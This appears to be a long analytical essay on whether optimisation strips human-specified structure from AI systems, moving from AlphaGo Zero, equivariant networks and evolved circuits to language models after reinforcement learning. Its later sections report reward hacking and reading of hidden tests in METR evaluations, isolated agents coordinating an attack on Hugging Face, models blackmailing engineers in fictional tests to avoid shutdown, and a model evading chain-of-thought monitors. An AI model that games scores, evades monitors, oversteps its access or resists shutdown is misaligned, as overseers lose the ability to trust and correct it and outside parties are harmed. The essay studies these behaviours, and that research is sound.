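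For the 2017 program AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games and the hand-designed features. The program started with random weights and played against itself. At each move, the tree search improved on the network's own suggestions, and training then adjusted the network to minimise

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

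Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, π and p are the move probabilities from the search and the network, and θ is the network's weights. The first term penalises wrong forecasts, and the second penalises disagreement with the search. The third penalises large weights, a mild preference for simplicity that the designers added by hand. The goal of winning enters the formula through z.

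After three days of training by self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. To isolate the effect of human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

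The improvement came from better network design as well as more computation, so knowledge of how to build networks was still necessary after knowledge of Go no longer was. A newer type of network raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later played some new ones more often. Training can therefore recover human knowledge that designers removed, if that knowledge helps the program win.

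*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. The new program, AlphaZero, didn't use this fact because it isn't true of chess. It also used nearly the same settings for all three games. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. It also lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluated positions using hand-designed features such as king safety and pawn structure.

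Silver and colleagues think some of Stockfish's techniques would probably have improved AlphaZero too, but they left them out to study learning from self-play alone. AlphaZero's results therefore don't show that the best possible program would contain no human knowledge. The trained networks were also less general than the method. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

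AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out the position after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed this as well in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Their program, MuZero, turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and learns how each move changes that state. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of good moves, the eventual result and any immediate reward, so it doesn't have to correspond to a real board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

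| Program | Human knowledge removed | Human knowledge that remained | Goal in board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | hand-written evaluation of positions | human games, designed features, rules, symmetries | win |
| AlphaGo Zero | human games, designed features | rules, board grid, symmetries | win |
| AlphaZero | symmetries, most tuning for each game | rules, board grid | win, or else draw |
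| MuZero | rules inside the search | board grid, results of real games | win, or else draw |

This supports claim (c) for knowledge of how to play, but the goal hardly changed. MuZero still scores a loss, draw and win as −1, 0 and +1. The search itself does not favour winning, because the same method would have learned to lose if the designers had reversed the signs.

AlphaGo Zero did remove one human influence on the objective. AlphaGo's first stage of training rewarded it for playing like a person, which may have preserved habits that had nothing to do with winning. AlphaGo Zero's training did not reward those habits. Anyone who valued them for their own sake would have had to include them in the score.

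### Symmetries that designers keep or drop

Games are an unusually favourable case for removing knowledge, since a program can generate unlimited practice and the rules determine exactly who won. In other fields, the argument has centred on symmetry. A network f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set, such as all rotations. If someone rotates a molecule, for example, an equivariant network's predicted forces rotate with it. An unconstrained network has to learn this from examples, usually through data augmentation, in which developers add rotated copies of the training data.

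In image recognition, a convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns most of the relations between them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced this design. The transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images but better after pre-training on 300 million, which fits Sutton's lesson. However, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., 2023) reported that convolutional networks performed about as well when they received similar amounts of computation. More data had made the built-in structure less necessary, but the structure did not hurt performance.

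AlphaFold 3 is a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. According to *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), the model's developers found no benefit in equivariant designs and used data augmentation instead.

Brehmer and colleagues tested the general question by training an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant model did better with limited data, but data augmentation closed the gap when training was long enough. When computation was the limit, the equivariant model did better by a similar factor at every budget over a thousandfold range. However, the comparison measured computation in arithmetic operations, and the training times of two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten.

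Even the ordinary transformer had human knowledge built into it. It always moved each object as a rigid whole, and the order of the inputs made no difference. In preliminary tests, enforcing rigidity improved performance substantially.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect. (This is Khang Ngo, not Richard Ngo.) They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. In each case, the error fell with computation C approximately as

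L(C) = F × C^(−γ).

Networks with richer built-in symmetry also had a larger exponent γ, so their proportional advantage grew as models grew. It would have stayed constant if symmetry affected only F. If γ were 0.3 for one network and 0.2 for another, for example, each thousandfold increase in computation would double the ratio between their errors. Training an unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not seem to give the same benefit.

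These results contradict the idea that built-in structure always loses its value at scale. But each model had to fit on a single graphics processor, so the trend may not continue in much larger models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out standard transformers, which were unstable in their tests. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a general-purpose transformer that learns the symmetry through an extra training objective. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained models run very efficiently once trained but often need longer training to infer the symmetries and conservation laws.

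Energy conservation is harder to do without than rotational symmetry. A conservative model first predicts the energy V of a group of atoms, then calculates the force on each atom as the rate at which V falls when that atom moves. Some recent models predict the forces directly, because calculating them from V typically requires two to three times as much computation to run the model. Forces predicted directly may not correspond to any energy, so atoms that return to their starting positions may have gained energy from nothing.

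Small errors of this kind can accumulate. Suppose a particle of mass 1 circles a centre at a distance of 1, held there by a pull equal to its distance from the centre. Its total energy is 1. If an erroneous force 1% as strong as the pull always pushes the particle along its direction of travel, it acts over a path of length 2π in the first orbit and adds about 0.06, or 6%, to the energy. Later orbits add more. A 1% force error might look acceptable in an accuracy test, but a long simulation would fail.

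Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, found several such problems in models that predict forces directly. Simulations of moving atoms could become unstable, and searches for a molecule's most stable shape could follow the forces around a loop without settling. Dropping rotational symmetry does much less harm, because a model can learn the symmetry from rotated examples, whereas no such transformation of the inputs teaches energy conservation. Bigi and colleagues recommend pre-training a model on direct forces, which takes less computation, and then fine-tuning it to derive its forces from an energy.

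Here the engineers dropped a constraint to save computation and then found that users needed it. Average force error was an incomplete score, much like the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. The engineers could restore the constraint because they knew the relevant law of physics and could see the simulations fail, but there is no comparable equation for human values.

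### Circuits that people didn't draw

In hardware, the clearest example of search discarding human conventions is an experiment that Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson gave an evolutionary algorithm a 100-cell corner of a chip whose circuits could be reconfigured. The algorithm kept the circuits that best distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and combined and mutated them to make new ones. He didn't supply a clock, the regular signal that engineers use to keep the parts of a digital circuit in step.

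After a few thousand generations, the best circuit could tell the tones apart using fewer than half the cells. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The algorithm had apparently exploited physical details of that particular chip.

Engineers use clocks and separate their components partly so that people can understand a circuit and reproduce it. Thompson's score didn't reward circuits for being understandable or reproducible, and the result was neither. It used few parts, but it wasn't simple in every sense, since a full explanation would have to include the electrical peculiarities of those cells. The circuit still distinguished the tones, as he intended, because he had put that goal into the score.

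Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues produced similarly unfamiliar designs for radio chips in 2024. They trained a network to predict how a metal pattern would affect radio signals, then used it to search for patterns with the properties they wanted. Engineers usually start from regular templates, but many of the new patterns looked random. Sengupta said that people can't really understand the designs, but that the designs can work better. People still specified the required performance and had to check for designs that didn't work.

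We should be cautious about treating such a history as a fair contest between designs. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks, for example, benefited from graphics processors developed for video games. Unconstrained networks may have a similar advantage over equivariant ones, which often use current processors less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore measured training time as well as the number of operations, and equivariant networks still scaled better. Their advantage might be larger on chips that suited them better.

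### Programs found by search

Automated search also produces software. The programs it finds can be shorter, stranger or more readable than human ones, depending on how the search scores them and which language it uses.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2023, uses a language model to propose short functions, runs them and returns the best ones to the model for improvement. One task was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch found a program that constructs a set of 512 points, where the previous record was 496. The program is much shorter than a list of the points, and mathematicians can read it to look for the underlying pattern. The researchers chose to search for programs instead of lists of points, and the language model had learned to program from human code.

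AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind described in the same year, searched for sorting routines in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Its routine for three numbers took 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five took 42 instead of 46. Part of the saving came from omitting a step that looks necessary but whose result earlier steps already guarantee. The score rewarded correctness and efficiency but not clarity, and the routines are harder to follow than the longer human versions.

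AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the approach of FunSearch to larger programs. It produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google's engineers preferred this rule to a solution based on deep reinforcement learning, partly because people could read the code, find faults in it and predict what it would do. Readability therefore affected which design they chose, even though it wasn't part of the automatic score.

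### An Occam argument about design history

One might draw a more general conclusion from this history about the goals of advanced AI. The following argument is a reconstruction that builds on a line in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue in which a pessimist tells an optimist that, as optimisers get more powerful, anything their objective does not explicitly value won't survive.

(1) Advanced AI systems come from a long chain of optimisation, which includes the design of chips, software and networks as well as training.

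(2) Each stage keeps whatever raises its score and discards or ignores the rest.

(3) No stage selects for human preferences as such.

(4) By Occam's razor, an account of these systems should include only what the selection explains.

(5) The simplest account of an advanced AI system therefore includes no human preferences.

Step (4) concerns the simplicity of our hypothesis about the system, not of the algorithm the system runs. Thompson's circuit has a short history but was very hard to explain. So even if the argument worked, it wouldn't show that an AI system's goals were simple.

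Step (2) is also weaker than it looks, because a feature that the objective ignores can persist if it doesn't lower the score. Competition for resources would change this, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

The most serious problem is step (3). Human data, buyers and designers belong to the history that the argument describes. Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* suggests that the model predicts this text by copying the steps in human thinking. Companies then train the model on human ratings, customers decide which products to pay for, and engineers choose the scores. Explaining human-shaped structure therefore requires no extra assumption. An account without these influences would be shorter, but it couldn't explain why a language model writes English or why AlphaZero tries to win.

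The pessimist replies that training has selected a system for seeming good to people. This argument is better because he accepts that people influenced the result and asks which of their preferences did so. He gives the example of breeders who select the chickens that lay the most eggs in a coop. This can produce aggressive birds that make their neighbours less productive. The breeders' preference affected the result, but through a measure that bullying could also improve.

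He also points to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about other things. The optimist answers that evolution gave very sparse feedback, while developers can give billions of examples of the output they expect, which leaves less room for surprising solutions. She also mentions dogs, which people have bred to be loyal.

The pessimist then estimates how precise the feedback must be. If an acceptable future requires 100 particular bits in an AI system's goals, a random guess has about one chance in 10^30 of getting them right. The training data contain far more than 100 bits, but most of them concern facts and language. Neither character estimates how many relate to the system's goals. The optimist suspects that an approximate match to human values might be good enough, which would require fewer bits.

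A weaker version of the Occam argument is still reasonable despite these objections. We shouldn't expect a system to have acquired a human preference if no data, score, buyer or designer ever favoured it. But this doesn't support the conclusion that advanced systems will have no human preferences at all.

### When AI systems do the designing

The reply to step (3) depends on people continuing to influence the design process. A 2026 essay on the economics website Econlib largely accepts Sutton's lesson but argues that human insight has moved from encoding intelligence to steering the systems that learn it. A reader responded that leading AI companies are trying to automate AI research, so people may be much less directly involved in future designs.

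The available figures suggest this has begun, but most come from the companies themselves. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

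Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on two research questions from unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Automated engineering alone need not remove human preferences. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games and became much better at a goal that people had chosen. But it had an exact test of success, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Research has no such rules, and in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, people made the final judgement. If AI systems also decided which results count as good, which data to train on and which designs to keep, people would have fewer chances to influence the outcome. Some influence would remain through models that had learned from human writing, but nobody knows how well it would last over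 many generations of design.

Whether people can understand the designs would also matter. Google's engineers could read AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, so they could choose it for its clarity. With circuits like Thompson's, reviewers can check whether the output is correct but have little idea how the circuit produces it. They can therefore select only for what their tests measure, even if they remain formally in charge.

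## What has been observed in large language models after reinforcement learning

Training for the most advanced language models combines conditions that the earlier experiments studied separately. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can score. Outsiders can't repeat this training with one thing changed, so most public evidence about these models' goals comes from documents that developers and independent evaluators published in 2025 and 2026.

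### Passing tests by breaking the rules

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the intended task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reward hacking disrupted the attempt. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

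METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered tests or answers that were supposed to stay hidden. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
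| failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | (beyond the tests' reliable range) |

How we count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if we discard the attempts in which it cheated and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the 70% rate puts the task within the model's 50% horizon.

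METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

The rules of each task are structure that humans specify, and breaking them affects METR's score only when METR notices. If scoring in training also missed violations, reinforcement learning would strengthen cheating because it earned higher scores, as the behavioural selection model predicts. This would happen whether or not "score well" was a simple goal. METR's tests can't show whether it happened to GPT-5.6 Sol.

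In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used fixed rules to score mathematics and code because it had found that neural networks trained as judges were susceptible to reward hacking. For general requests it used networks that predict human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps could have led the model to exploit the predicted preferences. This limit is a practical example of the early stopping that Maier and colleagues recommend.

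### The agents that studied their scorer

A more serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. The instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

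Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they conclude that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that would score them, rather than to steal answers. They had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive it found. It labelled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail.

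The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route. They spent days looking for ways to satisfy this imagined check. They were reasoning about what a particular scorer would accept and planning accordingly, which a simple reflex of repeating whatever had earned reward before would not explain.

The goal "maximise my own score" doesn't fit all of the agents' behaviour either. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Several of these volunteers believed their own score was already lost, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One agent abandoned an experiment because the experiment threatened that agent's own task. Others shared discoveries that didn't improve their own score, and wrote that they wanted to help their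 peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration, which might explain why they accepted requests from each other.

A few agents also acted on ethical concerns. One refused to take part in the attack. Another asked the group whether to email a real person to request access to data, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did, even though many had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

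The incident therefore looks more like a mixture of drives than the pursuit of one simple objective. The sample is also unusual, because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat, and the investigators studied only agents that had found the other agents.

### A simple objective or a habit tied to context

The goal "score well" would have low conditional complexity, because it is short to state and a pre-trained model already has the concepts of a test and an examiner. But a collection of narrower habits, such as looking for the hidden tests whenever a coding task seems impossible, could produce much of the same behaviour.

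METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. This effect could come from habits, but it could also come from a model that pursues a high score in every situation and uses the wording to predict what the scorer would reject.

Earlier work by Anthropic provides stronger evidence that a model's behaviour depends on context. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions in 2025. Standard alignment training then made the model behave safely in response to chat-like prompts, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. But a model with a single hidden objective could also produce this pattern if it had learned that developers usually check its behaviour in chats.

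Three experiments could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Experiment | A model that wants a high score | A model with habits from coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Give it an unfamiliar kind of task and explain how the score works | looks for ways to exploit the score | mostly does the task |
| Tell it that passing the visible tests will lower its score | stops trying to pass them | still tries to pass them |
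| Keep the tests but tell it that nobody will record a score | has no reason to cheat | cheats about as often as before |

The last two work only if the model believes what the researchers tell it, and a model that has seen many evaluations may not. Researchers could also use Brown and Young's method from the maze experiments, offering a model many pairs of outcomes in several kinds of task and checking whether one ranking of outcomes predicts its choices in all of them. Some failures may not fit any ranking. Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* considers the possibility that AI systems fail by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

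Even if these experiments showed that a model pursued its score everywhere, they wouldn't establish that training favoured this goal for its simplicity, because reinforcement learning directly rewards pursuing the score. To isolate the effect of simplicity, researchers would have to train models in situations where a simpler goal and a more complicated one earned the same reward.

### What readable reasoning costs

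Many recent models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps, which helps them find mistakes and detect bad intentions. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't require the steps to be readable.

DeepSeek-AI tested something close to this with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a pre-trained model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples of reasoning, because it suspected that human patterns would limit what the model could discover. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in their designated places. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers combined the results of several attempts at each problem.

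The model's reasoning became longer during training, with more checking and more alternative approaches. The reward did not penalise length. The reasoning also became harder to read, partly because the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

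DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the right language, so 180 out of 200 words earns 0.9. It reports that this caused "a slight degradation" in performance, but it kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. This preference conflicted with the original score and was preserved because DeepSeek-AI made it part of the reward.

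Other researchers have found a larger conflict. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a small model to reason and answer in the language of the question. Removing the reward for language consistency made the model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) also found that reasoning drifts during reinforcement learning towards the language that dominated pre-training, and that performance in less common languages drops severely.

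These results resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since, to gain accuracy, the models gave up an attribute that the score omitted. But they moved towards the human language they had learned best, rather than towards a compact private code. Although English is very complicated in absolute terms, a model pre-trained mostly on English needs little extra training to reason in it. Any preference for simplicity here would therefore be relative to the pre-trained model.

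Longer training or a different design might have other effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary text.

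OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of this drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less, not because it behaved better. The loss of monitorability also does not show that Astra's reasoning had become simpler, since controlling what it writes is an additional ability.

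The design of the network can also affect how much reasoning appears in words. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes signals through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique, which might eventually leave people unable to follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead the creation of an industry standard.

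This is a current example of claim (c), that engineers remove human-specified structure as methods improve. Readable reasoning may be lost because it has a downside and the main score doesn't reward it. Developers can protect it by adding a reward for it, as DeepSeek did, or by neither rewarding nor penalising it. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, since penalising a model for what it writes there could teach it to conceal its intentions.

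### Assistants as characters

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this earlier learning continues to shape how AI assistants behave. To predict the next words of a story, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want, so in pre-training it learns to simulate a wide range of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

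On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant inserts security flaws into code without telling the user, it is more likely to be malicious, so training on such examples makes malicious behaviour more likely elsewhere. This would explain emergent misalignment. It also predicts that the effect will disappear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because complying with a request isn't evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues report that it does, even though the code is the same.

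MacDiarmid and colleagues found similar evidence. When they gave the model documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character, the emergent misalignment went away. What the model learned from cheating therefore depended on what cheating means to people. A preference for short descriptions could have produced this result only if the descriptions had a great deal of human-derived structure to refer to.

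The character account may also explain why a model states a very simple goal. When Anthropic's researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with the goal of making paperclips. A machine that fills the world with paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and closely resembles the squiggle maximiser. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think the model produced a plausible secret for an AI character, based on the text it was trained on. A simple goal in a model's output may therefore come from what people have written about AI rather than from the model's own objective.

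The same caution applies to tests that use invented dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. A model could do this to preserve itself or because blackmail seems to fit the story, and the two causes might need different remedies.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. On one view, the underlying model only simulates the character and has no aims of its own. On another, it plays the character for reasons nobody understands. Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved measurably differently from models instructed to play an evil character, which is another reason for caution.

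Marks and colleagues raise as an open question whether more reinforcement learning would weaken the influence of the characters. In the online discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, a commenter called this question especially important and pointed to a published scenario in which training for agency eventually uses more computation than pre-training and begins to change what the model is.

After a good deal of training, the agents in the Hugging Face incident still apologised for false alarms, appealed to fairness and wrote about altruism. This is consistent with human-derived character persisting through training, although their training in collaboration could have produced similar language. Either way, resembling people didn't stop them from attacking a company. Human structure can survive optimisation without the particular restraints that developers want.

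### Changing the text about AI

If models build the Assistant partly from training text about AI, changing that text should change how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pre-training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

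The researchers then presented each model with thousands of situations and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own. Some of the questions had matching invented documents, and others did not. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
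|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions that the documents did not cover, while the effect of text about badly behaved AI was much smaller and limited to the questions covered. Filtering helped less than adding good examples, possibly because the good examples often described an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the model trained on filtered text had read almost nothing about such choices.

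The difference persisted after identical further training on conversations and human preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text. The model that had read extra text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for the later training to target.

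The invented documents still had a large effect when they were added only in the last 1% of pre-training. Training on them lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

All four models had the same architecture, so any general bias towards simple functions should have been much the same in each. The large differences in their answers came from a small share of the text, so nobody could have predicted the answers from the architecture's simplicity bias alone. Simplicity may still have mattered, because pre-training changes which behaviour takes the least further training to reach.

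But choosing between two written options does not show that a model has an objective. The models may only have learned from the documents how an AI assistant is expected to behave, and they were too weak for tests that required them to act on their choices. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, and did not use the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that is now common at leading companies. The extra text did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the models on harmful data. It is therefore still unknown whether the effect of good examples in pre-training would survive heavy optimisation for a score that rewards cheating.

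OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improvement to changes in the pre-training data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, but its overview does not separate the two effects.

### Selection after training

Developers also choose which trained models to use and release. OpenAI reports that it has added an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before the company uses them internally. The evaluation can block a model for its behaviour, however capable the model is. This is a clear case of selection for a human preference itself, contrary to the assumption in the Occam argument about design history that such selection never happens.

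Such selection can favour only what the tests detect. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which sixty behave well, thirty misbehave openly and ten misbehave only when nobody is checking. If the tests reject 27 of the openly misbehaving models and none of the others, the share that behave well rises from 60% to 82% (60 of 73). But covert models now make up ten of the thirteen that misbehave, up from ten of forty. If developers also retrain rejected models until they pass, the retraining may teach some of them to hide their misbehaviour.

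METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's methods would also have caught worse tendencies. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes the evidence difficult to use, because either more or less misbehaviour could be a bad sign. Interpreting a change requires independent evidence about how well the tests detect misbehaviour.

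Published incidents are a selected sample too. Someone must notice an incident, consider it important and decide to disclose it, and companies often control the data. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face incident. People are more likely to investigate dramatic cases than the many tasks that models complete as intended, so we can't estimate from a list of incidents how common a motive is.

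Investigators have to infer motives from what models write. To study the Hugging Face incident, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for analysing about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Wijk and colleagues say the model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and might have misled them without their noticing. Even an accurate summary of an agent's reasoning would not show what in training had produced that reasoning, or that it caused the agent's actions.

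The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. With access to those runs, a developer could test this directly by starting from a version of the model saved before the suspected run, repeating the training with the exploitable tasks repaired, and comparing how often the original and retrained models cheat on new tasks. If the repaired training removed most of the cheating, the reward would be the likely cause; if not, investigators would have more reason to look at pre-training and the network's own biases.
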